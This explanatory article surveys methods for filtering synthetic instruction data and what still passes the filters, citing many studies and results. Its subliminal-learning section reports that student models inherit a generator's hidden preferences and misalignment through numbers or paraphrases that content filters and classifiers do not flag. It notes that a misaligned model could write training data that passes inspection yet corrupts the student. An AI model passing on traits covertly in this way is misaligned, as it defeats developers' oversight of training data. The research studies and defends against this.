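| Benchmark | Random 9,229 | Filtered 9,229 | All 52,002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBH (difficult reasoning) | 31.89 | 33.76 | 33.01 |
| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 25.88 | 26.03 | 25.87 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 11.59 | 12.20 | 11.69 |
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 36.93 | 38.78 | 40.86 |

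Choosing examples by grade gave better results than choosing them at random on every benchmark, but its advantage over the full dataset was less than a point on three of them. On MMLU, discarding 82% of the data lowered the score by about two points, and the larger student also lost almost two points.

The filter also changed the mix of tasks. It removed 88% of the examples that mentioned Java, Python, C++ or C#, leaving 85 of 718. Chen and colleagues say this is why the smaller student showed no advantage in coding.

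### What the grade measures

Most of the examples that the filter removed scored just below its threshold of 4.5, and ChatGPT had not judged them wrong. With a threshold of 4.0, about 39,000 examples would have passed. Because ChatGPT graded in half points, roughly 30,000 examples must have scored exactly 4.0, which is about 70% of everything the filter removed. One of them compared commercial banks with investment banks, and ChatGPT rated the response as mostly accurate but not detailed enough.

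Chen and colleagues also applied the filter to Dolly, a set of 15,000 prompts and responses written by people at the company Databricks. Only 2,996 scored at least 4.5. One person had defined a bicameral legislature as a "legislative body comprised of two separate chambers." ChatGPT rated this accurate, clear and concise, but gave it a 4.0 because it lacked additional information or examples. Another person, asked for at least seven crops grown in California, listed seven. That response also got a 4.0, because California grows others.

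Detail raised these grades even though the prompt specified only accuracy. But short answers did not always lose points; "George Washington" got a 5.0 as the name of the first US president.

ChatGPT also made obvious mistakes. One Alpaca task was to classify a banana as animal or vegetable, and the response was "Animal: No, it's a vegetable." ChatGPT gave the response a 2.0 on the grounds that it had classified the banana as an animal. A current model would probably make fewer such mistakes, but it could still favor longer answers.

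A preference for detail is a problem for the evaluation as well as the filter. If ChatGPT selects detailed responses and GPT-4 also rates them higher, the student model can win comparisons without being more useful. The human comparison offers some reassurance, although people may also prefer detail. Chen and colleagues did not compare their selection with the 9,229 longest responses, a test that would have shown how much of the gain came from length.

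They did control for another known bias. Model judges tend to favor a response because of its position in the prompt, so GPT-4 judged each pair in both orders. They also repeated the filtering with Claude 2, a model from a different company. Claude 2 selected about 8,000 examples, and the student trained on them beat the full-data model on three of four test sets, so the benefit does not depend on using ChatGPT as the filter.

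A grader might also favor text in its own style. ChatGPT passed 18% of Alpaca's responses, which came from another OpenAI model, and 20% of Dolly's human-written ones. A strong preference for its own style should have raised Alpaca's pass rate, but the two datasets contain different tasks, so the comparison is only weak evidence against such a preference.

Filtering the Dolly dataset did little harm. GPT-4 preferred the student trained on the 2,996 remaining examples, and the student's MMLU score fell by 0.4 points at the smaller model size and rose by 0.8 points at the larger one.

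### Checking an answer against a source

A model can judge an answer more reliably when it has a text to check it against. In *Domain-Adaptation through Synthetic Data*, Bashir, Khalid and colleagues (2026) generated question-answer pairs about German law from the wording of statutes. A reviewer model, given the same wording, rejected a pair if the statute could not answer the question, the answer went beyond the statute, or the pair repeated another. It kept 23,905 of 31,777 pairs (75%).

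Most of the rejected pairs had simple questions that often repeated each other. The reviewer accepted all 441 questions that combined several sections of law. Bashir and colleagues conclude that the reviewer mainly removed noise and repetition. It could also have missed mistakes in the hardest questions, where a generator is probably most likely to make them.

According to a model judge, the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 correctly answered 36.8% of open questions about the German civil code before training, 46.6% after training on a simpler dataset with no reviewer, and 76.4% after training on the reviewed data. The simpler dataset also lacked the harder types of question, so the comparison does not show how much the reviewer contributed.

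### Answering the question again

When a question has one short answer and no source to check it against, an agreement filter can have a model solve it several times, take the most common answer, and drop the question if too few attempts reached it. DS2-Instruct, for example, required three matching answers out of five. The reasoning is that wrong answers tend to vary, while correct ones are all the same. But attempts can also disagree because a sound question is difficult, so the filter loses some good questions.

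Yu, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025), in *CoT-Self-Instruct*, propose a stricter test called Answer-Consistency. Their generator writes a question and an answer. A model then attempts the question several times without seeing that answer, and the filter keeps the example only if the model's most common answer matches the generator's.

Suppose a model attempts a problem 16 times. Nine attempts give 42, four give 40 and three give 36. The generator's answer was 36. Because 56% of the attempts give 42, an agreement filter with a 50% threshold keeps the problem and labels it 42. Answer-Consistency drops the problem because the most common answer, 42, doesn't match the generator's answer, 36.

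A mismatch between the majority answer and the generator's answer is useful evidence because the generator reached its answer in a different way. It may have chosen the numbers to give a particular result, or worked through the solution while writing the problem. A mismatch means that either the majority answer is wrong or the question as written differs from the problem the generator solved.

Answer-Consistency is not always stricter than an agreement filter, because it sets no minimum share for the most common answer. If six attempts gave 42, five gave 40 and five gave 36, an agreement filter would drop the problem. Answer-Consistency would keep it if the generator's answer was also 42.

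Neither filter helps when every attempt contains the same mistake. Suppose a problem asks how many posts a straight 100-meter fence needs, with one every 10 meters and one at each end. The answer is 11, but a model might divide 100 by 10 and get 10 in all 16 attempts. If the generator made the same mistake, the attempts all agree with each other and with the generator's answer, so both filters keep the problem with the wrong label. This is a real risk when the same model writes and solves the problems, and using a different model to solve them would help only if it made different mistakes.

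### Reasoning before writing a question

Yu and colleagues tested these filters on data from their own method, in which the generator reasons before it finishes a new task. In condensed form, the prompt for math and science questions reads:

```
Seed Question 1: [a question]
Seed Question 2: [a question]
1. Write a brand-new, self-contained question of comparable difficulty.
   The answer must be a single value that is easy to check.
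2. Reason step by step, solve the new question and give the final answer.
```

The seeds were 893 questions from s1k, a small collection of difficult problems. Qwen3-4B wrote the new questions, and its base version was the student. The student learned from rewards rather than by copying outputs. It attempted each question 16 times, and a program rewarded the attempts whose final answer matched the label, so a wrong label directly rewarded wrong answers.

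The scores below are averages over two sets of competition problems, a general math benchmark and a set of graduate-level science questions:

| Training data | Examples | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 36.1 |
| s1k questions | 893 | 44.6 |
| OpenMathReasoning, a public dataset | 10,000 | 47.5 |
| Self-Instruct, answers written without reasoning | 5,000 | 42.7 |
| Self-Instruct, answers written with reasoning | 5,000 | 49.5 |
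| The same, with an agreement filter | 3,467 | 53.6 |
| CoT-Self-Instruct | 5,000 | 53.0 |
| The same, with an agreement filter | 4,034 | 55.1 |
| The same, with Answer-Consistency | 2,926 | 57.2 |
| Answer-Consistency, with more data | 10,000 | 58.7 |

Filtering improved the score even though it left fewer examples. The researchers also compared datasets of 893 examples each, to separate the effect of quality from that of quantity. The student scored 50.9 when trained on unfiltered CoT-Self-Instruct data and 54.2 when the data was filtered by Answer-Consistency. It scored much lower when trained on the same number of s1k questions, but those are deliberately difficult, so a small student may rarely have earned a reward on them.

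Better generation improved the score more than filtering did. Having the model reason about both the question and the answer raised the score from 42.7 to 53.0, and the best filter then added 4.2 points. Answer-Consistency depends on a generator that can solve its own problems. When the generator answered without reasoning, only 646 of its 5,000 answers matched the majority answer.

The filters helped less when the weaker base model supplied the labels. Across three generated datasets, filtering by agreement changed the average score by +0.8, −0.7 and +2.1 points. This is to be expected, because majority answers are less reliable when the model often gets problems wrong.

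### Judging a prompt by its worst response

Checking whether repeated answers agree doesn't work for open-ended requests such as "write a toast for my sister's wedding", because good responses can differ. For these, Yu and colleagues used Rejecting Instruction Preferences (RIP). A model writes several responses to an instruction, a reward model scores each one, and the lowest score becomes the instruction's score.

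Suppose one instruction gets responses with scores of 6, 6, 5 and 5, and another gets 9, 7, 5 and 1. Both average 5.5, but RIP uses the lowest score, so it gives the first a 5 and the second a 1. The lowest score may be useful because a vague or confusing instruction may sometimes get a good response by luck, but some responses will be based on a misreading.

The original method keeps every instruction that scores above a fixed threshold. Yu and colleagues found that this changed the mix of topics, because some topics get higher scores than others. They instead generated 32 instructions from each pair of seeds and kept only the highest-scoring one.

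For open-ended tasks, the researchers prompted the generator to list what two seed instructions have in common, plan a new instruction, and then write it. The seeds came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. The researchers sorted them into eight categories and drew each pair from the same category, because combining, say, a story request with a coding task could produce an unnatural instruction.

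The student was Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. It wrote 64 responses to each instruction, a reward model helped pick a better and a worse one, and training made the student more likely to write the better one. Two model judges then scored the student on two benchmarks:

| Training instructions | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4o | Arena-Hard, GPT-4 Turbo | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
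| None | 27.3 | 21.3 | 32.0 | 27.8 | 27.1 |
| WildChat | 49.1 | 43.0 | 52.7 | 42.6 | 46.8 |
| WildChat with RIP | 57.6 | 44.5 | 59.1 | 41.7 | 50.7 |
| Self-Instruct | 52.9 | 46.0 | 51.8 | 39.2 | 47.4 |
| Self-Instruct with RIP | 55.2 | 46.1 | 55.6 | 39.5 | 49.1 |
| CoT-Self-Instruct | 58.5 | 48.6 | 62.0 | 46.7 | 53.9 |
| CoT-Self-Instruct with RIP | 63.2 | 49.4 | 60.2 | 45.8 | 54.7 |

RIP raised all three averages, most for the human instructions (3.9 points) and least for CoT-Self-Instruct (0.8). Yu and colleagues suggest that human data is noisier and so benefits more from filtering. For CoT-Self-Instruct, the whole gain came from AlpacaEval, while both Arena-Hard scores fell. It seems fair to say that the new prompt clearly helped and that adding RIP to it made little difference.

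The generated instructions beat the human ones even without a filter. When training collected new responses as the student improved, CoT-Self-Instruct with RIP averaged 67.1, against 63.1 for unfiltered WildChat. But the generator's seeds were 4,000 WildChat instructions that RIP had already selected from 20,000, so the generated data started from the fifth of the human data that the reward model ranked highest.

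Another reason for caution is that a filter's measured effect can depend on which model judges the outputs. For a version of the prompt with shorter reasoning, RIP raised the AlpacaEval score from 56.5 to 59.0 with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, but lowered it from 44.3 to 37.7 with GPT-4o.

Yu and colleagues also report that the judge often gives longer responses higher scores, so a student can learn to write longer responses during training. Their generated instructions made this worse because they were complex and required long responses. To limit the effect, the researchers chose the shorter response when two had similar scores. The same reward model scored the instructions for RIP and the responses for training, so any bias in that model could affect the data twice.

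### Stopping bad examples early

Most filters examine finished examples, so the developer has already paid to generate the ones they discard. In *Know When To Fold 'Em*, Chowdhury, Zawad and Yan (2026) check math and science examples while the model is still writing them. They apply simple rules at three points (after the question, halfway through the solution and at its end) to look for arithmetic errors, formatting problems and signs of invented content. Only examples that pass all three checks go on to a model judge.

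In one case, the generator multiplied 3 by 60 when the problem called for 4 by 60. An ordinary pipeline would have found the mistake after 875 tokens, whereas the early check stopped the solution after 254. Across five models and seven benchmarks, the researchers report token savings of 11% to 77%, although their own results show that one model saved only about 1% on a chemistry benchmark.

Stopping early also risks discarding an example that would have turned out well. To measure this, the researchers let the model finish 1,000 solutions per benchmark and checked which ones the rules would have stopped. On average, the rules would have rejected 3.2% of the good examples and missed 8.7% of the bad ones. "Good" means the example passed the final checks, so neither figure accounts for errors that those checks miss.

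### Estimating what a student would learn

A correct example can still be a waste of training time if the student already knows what it teaches. Some filters therefore try to measure an example's value to the student. One of the best known is instruction-following difficulty, or IFD, which compares how predictable an answer is with and without the instruction:

IFD = PPL(answer given instruction) / PPL(answer alone)

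PPL stands for perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between at each step. If an answer has a perplexity of 8 on its own and 4 after the instruction, its IFD is 0.5. This large drop suggests that the model can already follow the instruction. The method ranks examples with an IFD just below 1 highest, where the instruction helps only a little. Above 1, the instruction makes the answer harder to predict, so the instruction and answer probably don't belong together.

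The weakness of this measure is that a wrong answer is also hard to predict from the question. Lei, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *QAQ*, argue that IFD cannot tell a difficult example from a faulty one, and they measure the opposite direction. Their score shows how much easier the question becomes to predict once the model has seen the answer:

RMI = log PPL(question alone) − log PPL(question given answer)

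Reverse mutual information (RMI) measures how much an answer helps a model predict the question. If the answer reduces the question's perplexity from 20 to 5, the score is log 4, or about 1.4. Both very low and very high scores can indicate a problem. In one generated coding dataset, the question "Hi!" had an answer that began "compensated, let's get you the help you need", and the pair scored −0.13. Another question asked how to convert a "gritty sulla matrix" into a "fairly crisp supra array". These terms are meaningless, but the answer repeated them, which made the question easy to predict, and the pair scored 3.37.

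QAQ deals with this by using two models, one strong and one weak. It ranks each example's RMI among questions of similar perplexity, once with each model, and keeps the quarter of the data where the strong model's rank exceeds the weak model's by the most. A high rank with the strong model is meant to show that the question and answer fit, and a low rank with the weak model that there is something left to learn.

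Lei and colleagues compared this with other ways of choosing a quarter of the data. The programming students trained on the coding dataset and the other students on math solutions:

| Training data | HumanEval+ (programming) | MBPP+ (programming) | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond (science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 72.6 | 59.5 | 90.6 | 42.4 |
| Random quarter | 69.5 | 57.7 | 87.8 | 33.3 |
| IFD | 66.5 | 54.8 | 87.2 | 37.4 |
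| QAQ | 72.0 | 58.7 | 91.6 | 39.9 |

QAQ nearly matched the full data and beat the random quarter on all four tests. IFD did worse than the random quarter on three of them, which supports the argument that it selects faulty examples from noisy data. Each result comes from a single training run, so small differences are weak evidence.

The explanation for QAQ's success is less convincing. When the researchers chose the opposite quarter, where the weak model gave the higher rank, the student scored 62.4 on MBPP+, better than with all the data, but did worse on HumanEval+, at 67.1. Keeping examples with a moderately high RMI, between the 50th and 75th percentiles of the strong model's ranking alone, gave 72.6 on HumanEval+ and 58.5 on MBPP+, about the same as QAQ. The evidence is therefore better for avoiding extreme scores than for comparing two models.

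### Measuring the effect on training

Perplexity is an indirect guide to what a student will learn. *Let Training Guide Selection* (Wu, Lakdawala and colleagues, 2026) uses a method called FROST to estimate how a generated example would affect training. The method requires some real data for the same task. An example's gradient is a list of numbers that shows how a small change in each of the model's parameters would change its error on that example. If a generated example and the real data have similar gradients, training on the generated example should also reduce the error on the real data.

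FROST multiplies the gradient of a generated example by the average gradient of the real data, number by number, and adds the results. Suppose a model has two parameters and the average gradient of the real data is (3, 1). A generated example with the gradient (2, 1) scores 3 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 7, so it should help. One with the gradient (−1, 2) scores −3 + 2 = −1, so training on it would slightly increase the error on real data. To save computing time, FROST uses only part of the model's parameters.

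Individual scores are noisy, so the method first averages them over each batch of generated examples. If the average is moderate compared with recent batches, it keeps the whole batch. Otherwise, it filters the examples individually. This includes batches with unusually high averages, because in an image experiment, batches with very high scores gave a quick improvement that did not last.

One test of FROST involved turning questions into database queries, with 8,659 human-written examples and 34,636 generated ones. After training on the human-written examples alone, the student model got 57.1% of the test queries right. Adding all the generated examples raised this to 64.8%. Removing a fifth of the generated examples at random gave 64.1%, while removing the same number with FROST gave 65.7%. The generated data accounted for nearly all of the improvement, and filtering added about one point.

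FROST measures how useful an example is to a particular student model at a particular moment, so it may drop correct examples and keep incorrect ones. It also needs real examples of the task, which a developer does not have when a model has just invented the task.

### Comparison with a random sample

Beating the full dataset doesn't necessarily mean that a filter selected good examples, because a smaller random sample sometimes beats it too. Lei and colleagues found that a random quarter of a second coding dataset, generated with Magpie, slightly beat the full data on two of four tests and matched it on a third. IFD scored below the random quarter on all four.

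Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026), in *Rethinking Data Selection*, tested random selection more systematically. They used five difficulty scores to select subsets of 1% to 75% of the examples in three multiple-choice datasets, then trained Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B on each subset. One of the scores, like IFD, compares how likely the answer is with and without the question. Random selection was consistently competitive with all five scores and was often the best.

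The researchers' explanation is that the hardest examples in a dataset tend to resemble each other, so selecting only those leaves out much of the task. To measure this, they grouped similar examples into clusters and compared each cluster's share of the selection with its share of the full dataset. The student tended to be more accurate when the shares were closer, with a rank correlation between mismatch and accuracy of −0.71 to −0.90, depending on the model and dataset.

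A selection method based on this idea takes one example from each cluster and ignores difficulty. It did about as well as random selection on the three datasets, which is expected if a random sample already covers them. It did better than every other method on Tülu 3, a mixture of many kinds of instruction data, where a small random sample may not be balanced.

Other results are more favorable to filtering. The selection in *AlpaGasus* beat a random selection from Alpaca. *Importance-Aware Data Selection for Efficient LLM Instruction Tuning* (2025) reports that students trained on random samples of 1% to 15% of Alpaca always did worse than the original Alpaca model, while students trained on its own selection did better. In *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026), several methods that chose 10% of the data beat the full dataset on nearly every test. But the best method depended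 on the test, as IFD did better than DEITA on open-ended requests and worse on difficult reasoning.

The benefit of filtering may depend on the data, which would help explain why these findings differ. Pandia and colleagues' three main datasets are established benchmarks, which probably contain fewer errors than Alpaca, so a filter has less to remove. Their result is also about difficulty, so it does not show that checking answers is useless. But Guha and colleagues tested answer checks on generated data in OpenThoughts and found no significant benefit, so a filter will not necessarily help even when the data is noisy.

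The purpose of the training also matters. *Train on Validation (ToV)* (2025) first trains a model on a small sample of the target task, then chooses the candidate examples on which the model's predictions changed most. It beat random selection, but only by a little when the training data and the target came from the same source, since almost any example is then relevant. *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (2026) compares methods for choosing examples for a particular task and finds that none is always best. Gradient-based methods often did best when few examples were selected, but their advantage shrank as the number grew.

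## What passes the filters and still changes the trained model?

Most filters check one example at a time, so they miss problems that appear only across the whole dataset. If 900 of 1,000 generated biographies of software engineers describe men, each biography may still be accurate and well written, so the filter can pass all of them. A model trained on the data also picks up the generator's style, including its confident tone when it is wrong. In some experiments, the trained model has even picked up one of the generator's preferences from data that never mentioned that preference.

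### Style and ability

*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) trained open models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT responses collected from the web. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the trained models' answers to 255 prompts as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But on tests of academic knowledge, programming and factual questions, the trained models did no better than their base models and sometimes did worse.

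The students had mainly learned to sound like ChatGPT:

| Measure | LLaMA before training | After training | A second ChatGPT response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 81% | 83% |
| Correlation with the length of ChatGPT's answer | −0.11 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Authoritative tone, according to GPT-4 | 57% | 98% | 98% |

The student models matched ChatGPT almost as closely as ChatGPT matches itself when it answers the same prompt twice (last column). In one example, a student explained the difference between two learning algorithms with an overview, a list and a summary, as ChatGPT had, but the researchers judged the content completely inaccurate. The students also learned to refuse questionable requests, which made their output less toxic.

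Narrower data worked better. The 7-billion-parameter LLaMA's score on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, fell from 17% to 10% after training on the general ChatGPT data. The researchers then had ChatGPT write 6,000 short question-answer pairs in the style of the test, and training on these raised the score to 22%, compared with ChatGPT's 31%. Format may explain part of both changes, because the test requires an exact match and the general data taught the model to write long answers.

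Later results support the point about style but suggest that "false promise" is too strong when training targets a single skill. For example, training on the million math problems generated from personas was enough for a small model to match a preview of GPT-4 Turbo on competition math. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues, 2026) reports training five small models on solutions they had written themselves to grade-school math problems, after removing solutions with wrong final answers. Scores on GSM8K rose by 25 percentage points on average. Because the models wrote the solutions, the training probably drew out an ability they already had, which fits Gudibande and colleagues' explanation of their own results.

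However, students do not simply become copies of the generator. *LLM See, LLM Do* (Shimabucoro, Ruder and colleagues, 2024) trained models on answers that Llama 2 7B and Mixtral gave to Alpaca's instructions. Llama's responses more than doubled in length after training on Mixtral's data, and so did Mixtral's after training on Llama's, which means they can't both have moved to the other's usual length. Toxicity rose in five of the six pairings, by up to 40%, whereas it had fallen in the 2023 study. The difference may be due to the starting models, since a base model can learn refusals from ChatGPT, while a model that already has safety training can lose some of it.

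### A preference passed on through numbers

A student can also acquire a trait that no reader would find in the data. Cloud, Le and colleagues reported this effect in July 2025 and called it subliminal learning. van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment, which works as follows:

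1. The generator receives a system prompt (standing instructions placed before a conversation) that tells it that it loves owls and thinks about them all the time.
2. It continues thousands of lists of random numbers, and a program discards any response that contains anything except numbers in the right format.
3. A student starts from the same model, without the owl prompt, and trains on 10,000 of the remaining responses.
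4. The researchers ask the student for its favorite animal in 50 different ways.

A second student trains on numbers generated without the owl prompt, which shows how much of the change comes from training on numbers alone.

*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that students in the original experiment chose owls 48 percentage points more often after training than before. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect with computer code and worked math solutions. When they trained a generator to behave badly, its students became misaligned too, even after the researchers removed numbers with negative associations. Gisler and colleagues point out that a misaligned model could therefore write training data that passes a content inspection but still makes the student misaligned.

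Lists of numbers are unlike most instruction data, so Gisler and colleagues tested ordinary sentences. They told GPT-4.1 nano that it loved dolphins and had it paraphrase statements about unrelated subjects, such as microscopes. A model judge scored each paraphrase from 0 to 1 for faithfulness, and the researchers kept only those above 0.95. They also removed any containing words associated with dolphins. A student model trained on the remaining paraphrases still chose dolphins 19 points more often than one trained on paraphrases from a neutral generator. The difference was 11 points for eagles, 2 to 3 points for elephants and wolves, and too small to distinguish from chance for owls.

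The researchers then had the dolphin-loving generator paraphrase insults, such as a claim that dolphins are vicious bullies. The student's preference for dolphins rose by 18 points, almost as much as before. A filter that checks a sentence's meaning would therefore be unlikely to stop the transfer. Statistical checks may not do much better. When van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell a panda-loving generator's numbers from ordinary ones, it scored 0.53, while guessing would score 0.50.

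### Why a shared base model matters

The effect is strongest when generator and student have the same base model. A simplified version of the mathematics in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) shows why. Suppose both models start with the same parameters, and training on some trait shifts the generator's parameters by a small amount Δ. Its output on an unrelated input then changes by about JΔ, where J lists how sensitive that output is to each parameter. Training the student to match the new output moves its parameters in the direction Jᵀ(JΔ). The overlap between this movement and the generator's own shift is:

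Δ · Jᵀ(JΔ) = ‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

A square can't be negative, so a small training step on any input never moves the student away from the generator. For example, suppose a model has two parameters, with Δ = (2, 1) and J = (1, −1). The output changes by 2 − 1 = 1, so the student moves in the direction (1, −1). Its second parameter moves the wrong way, but the overlap with Δ is 2 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 1, so the student moves closer to the generator overall. If the student has a different base model, its sensitivities are different and the guarantee no longer holds.

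The researchers tested their theory on a small network that recognizes handwritten digits and has some extra outputs with no assigned meaning. A student trained only to match a teacher's extra outputs, on images of random noise, recognized digits much better than chance. Language models are far larger and are trained over many steps, so the proof suggests how they might behave but doesn't guarantee it.

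A system prompt doesn't change the generator's parameters, so the owl experiment needs a further explanation. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that the prompt acts much like adding a fixed list of numbers, a steering vector, to the model's internal activity. The student learns a similar vector during training. When they removed the vector from the generator while it wrote its data, nearly all of the transfer disappeared. The vector affects the generator's choice of animal and, by accident, its choice of numbers. The effect on numbers differs between models, which would explain why another model learns little from the numbers.

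### How general the effect is

Replications have found very large effects in some cases and none in others. With Qwen 2.5 7B, van der Weijden and colleagues raised the share of answers naming Donald Trump as a favorite politician from 0.06% to 78%. But the same model became less likely to name elephants, dogs or tigers after training on data meant to promote them, and a Mistral model showed almost no effect for any trait. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports meaningful transfer from prompted preferences in only one of four models, and none for a full statement such as "AI is superior to humans".

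*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found the effect in all eight new kinds of training task it tested. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that a skill can also transfer. Accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to 59.8% after training on unrelated data.

Much of the disagreement is about how developers train the student. Many use LoRA, which leaves the original parameters fixed and trains a much smaller set of added ones. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect vanished when they trained all the parameters. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) show in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* that this conclusion depended on the amount of data. With 25,800 lists of numbers from a generator with a preference for cats, a student with the smallest LoRA setting named cats 87% of the time and a fully trained student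 only 3%. With 500,000 lists, full training also transferred the preference strongly. Repeating a small dataset many times did not have the same effect as adding new examples, so the risk is greater for developers who generate data in bulk.

Transfer does not strictly require a shared base model either. In an experiment called phantom transfer, a generator with a hidden preference, such as for the United Kingdom, answered Alpaca's instructions. Rules and a model judge removed any answers that seemed to reveal the preference, but students with other base models still picked it up. Feng and colleagues report that later analyses found faint traces of the preference in the text, which people and models could often recognize. The students may therefore have picked it up through ordinary learning from the meaning of the answers. But Feng and colleagues also found some weak transfer between different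 base models in their own experiments.

### Skew across the dataset

Social bias can enter a dataset without any biased prompt. In *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Li, Chen and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B write biographies of people in six professions, then trained the same model on a mix of these and real biographies. Some prompts deliberately introduced bias, while a neutral version did not mention gender or ask for a balance.

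Adding the generated biographies made the student better at identifying men's professions and worse at identifying women's. When the student recommended people for jobs, training on the neutral data produced the widest gaps between groups, wider than training on any of the deliberately biased sets. The researchers attribute this to the lack of gender balance. The training sets had only 3,600 examples, so the effect could be larger or smaller in a large instruction dataset.

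Labels can be imbalanced even if every one of them is correct. For grammar tasks, for example, GPT-3 wrote mostly grammatical sentences. Wang and colleagues say that such imbalances in Self-Instruct reflected GPT-3's existing biases. They also warn that feeding generated tasks back into the prompts could amplify stereotypes.

A developer can find this kind of skew by counting across the whole dataset, for example how often each label or gender appears, and then generate more of what is missing. The same counts can reveal a narrowing range of topics, but they only cover characteristics that someone has thought to count. Correcting the skew during training seems harder. The bias study tested marking generated text as possibly biased, masking words about social groups, and penalizing differences between generated and real text, but none worked consistently.

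### Changing the generator or the training

Using a generator from a different model family should greatly reduce subliminal learning. It does not stop the student from copying the generator's style, since the students in the 2023 study copied ChatGPT's style without being related to it. It may even make the student's style change more, because Shimabucoro and colleagues found that models changed less when trained on their own output than when trained on another model's.

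The same researchers also had several generators answer each prompt, and a program kept the answer that scored best on a chosen property. This reduced students' toxicity by up to 40% and increased the variety of their vocabulary by up to 43%. Choosing among several answers from a single generator also worked, so much of the benefit comes from selection. The method requires a score for the property, so it can't target a trait that nobody knows about. Mixing generators at random might dilute such a trait, but this experiment doesn't test that.

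Another option is to change the training, as Yanagisawa and colleagues did by adding a penalty for departing from the base model's predictions. The penalty was strongest in the first pass through the data. In the math experiments, ordinary training raised the average probability of naming the generator's favorite animal by 3.3 percentage points, and the penalty reduced that increase to 0.9. Scores on GSM8K still rose by 22 points, compared with 23 without the penalty, although Llama 3 8B lost about seven points of its gain. Paraphrasing the prompts was less reliable than the penalty.

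These results conflict with those of Feng and colleagues, who found that penalties for moving away from the base model strengthened the transfer. Some of their penalties limited changes to the parameters instead of the predictions. They also chose the learning rate that gave the strongest transfer in each case, which could cancel out the penalty's effect. Until someone tests both methods under the same conditions, a penalty is a poor substitute for checking the student model.

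### Testing the student

Testing the trained student can reveal effects that don't show in its training data, but it is easy to design a test that misses them. Nief and colleagues trained a student on numbers from a generator that favored wolves. The student named wolves 50% of the time when tested with the system prompt used in training, and 13% of the time with no system prompt. The form of the question also matters. Many of the students trained by Feng and colleagues answered "Qwen", their own name, when asked for a favorite animal in one word, but mentioned the generator's favorite in answers to everyday questions.

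Yanagisawa and colleagues found that a preference could appear during training and fade before the end, so a test of the finished model would miss it. A developer who stops training early could release the model when the preference is strongest. Preferences also shift somewhat after training on neutral data, so a test needs a control student trained on such data.

All of these tests look for a trait that the researchers planted. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* presents a method for discovering hidden traits without naming them in advance, and reports that the method can prevent their transfer without harming performance on the intended task. Gisler and colleagues suggest the simpler precautions of testing the generator itself for unwanted traits and recording which model wrote each part of the data.

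## Why is it hard to get data that is both correct and diverse?

A language model's most probable answers are correct more often than its unusual ones, but they are also more repetitive. Settings that favor unusual text therefore make the data more varied but introduce more mistakes. Developers can partly avoid this tradeoff by generating tasks and their answers separately.

### Why probable text is repetitive

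In the slides for *SimpleStrat*, a method for varying a model's answers, a model playing rock paper scissors chose rock 99 times out of 100. Rock is always a valid move, so a filter that checked each answer separately would accept them all, but a student model trained on these answers would learn to choose rock almost every time.

Raising the temperature makes unusual text more likely, at a cost. For *BARE*, researchers had the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B write 1,000 programming questions at each of three temperatures, then trained a student on each set:

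| Temperature | Mean similarity | Passed as real | Student accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.450 | 53% | 22.9% |
| 0.7 | 0.416 | 51% | 20.6% |
| 1.0 | 0.365 | 33% | 20.1% |

Mean similarity is the average cosine similarity between the embeddings of each pair of questions, so a lower number means more variety. In the quality test, GPT-4o saw one generated question among three real ones and picked the worst. The generated question passed as real if GPT-4o picked a different one. At the highest temperature, the questions were more varied but much easier to spot, and the student model was no more accurate. With 442 test questions, the differences in accuracy could be due to chance.

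Temperature mattered less when the prompts varied. For questions about Wikipedia passages, where the prompts drew on 100 different contexts, similarity fell only from 0.220 to 0.214 over the same range.

### How tuning narrows the output

Instruction-tuned models are usually more repetitive than their base models. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu et al., 2025) shows three stories that a model wrote in response to the opening "Without a goodbye". In all three, a woman named Elara has vanished and her side of the bed is cold. Some of these habits come from the training data. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes research that traced one open model's recurring use of the name Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in its post-training data.

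Zhang and colleagues argue that a major cause is people's taste for familiar text. Developers often train models on human ratings, and raters may prefer the more conventional of two equally good responses. To test this, the researchers took 6,874 pairs of responses that had the same rating for correctness. The response that a base model found more probable tended to get the higher rating for helpfulness. They express the reward for a response *y* to a prompt *x* as:

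r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π(y | x)

Here r_true is the response's real usefulness, π is the base model's probability for it, and α is the strength of the preference for typical text. The formula leaves out a noise term. The researchers estimated α at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. When a developer trains a model to maximize this reward, with the usual penalty β for moving away from the base model, the best possible result is:

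π*(y | x) ∝ π(y | x)^γ × exp(r_true(x, y) / β), where γ = 1 + α/β

If several responses are equally useful, the last factor is the same for all of them, so only γ changes their relative probabilities. Suppose a base model tells three equally good jokes with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If γ is 2, the probabilities become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, as they would at a temperature of 0.5. The chance that two requests get the same joke rises from 46% to 65%, even though the temperature hasn't changed.

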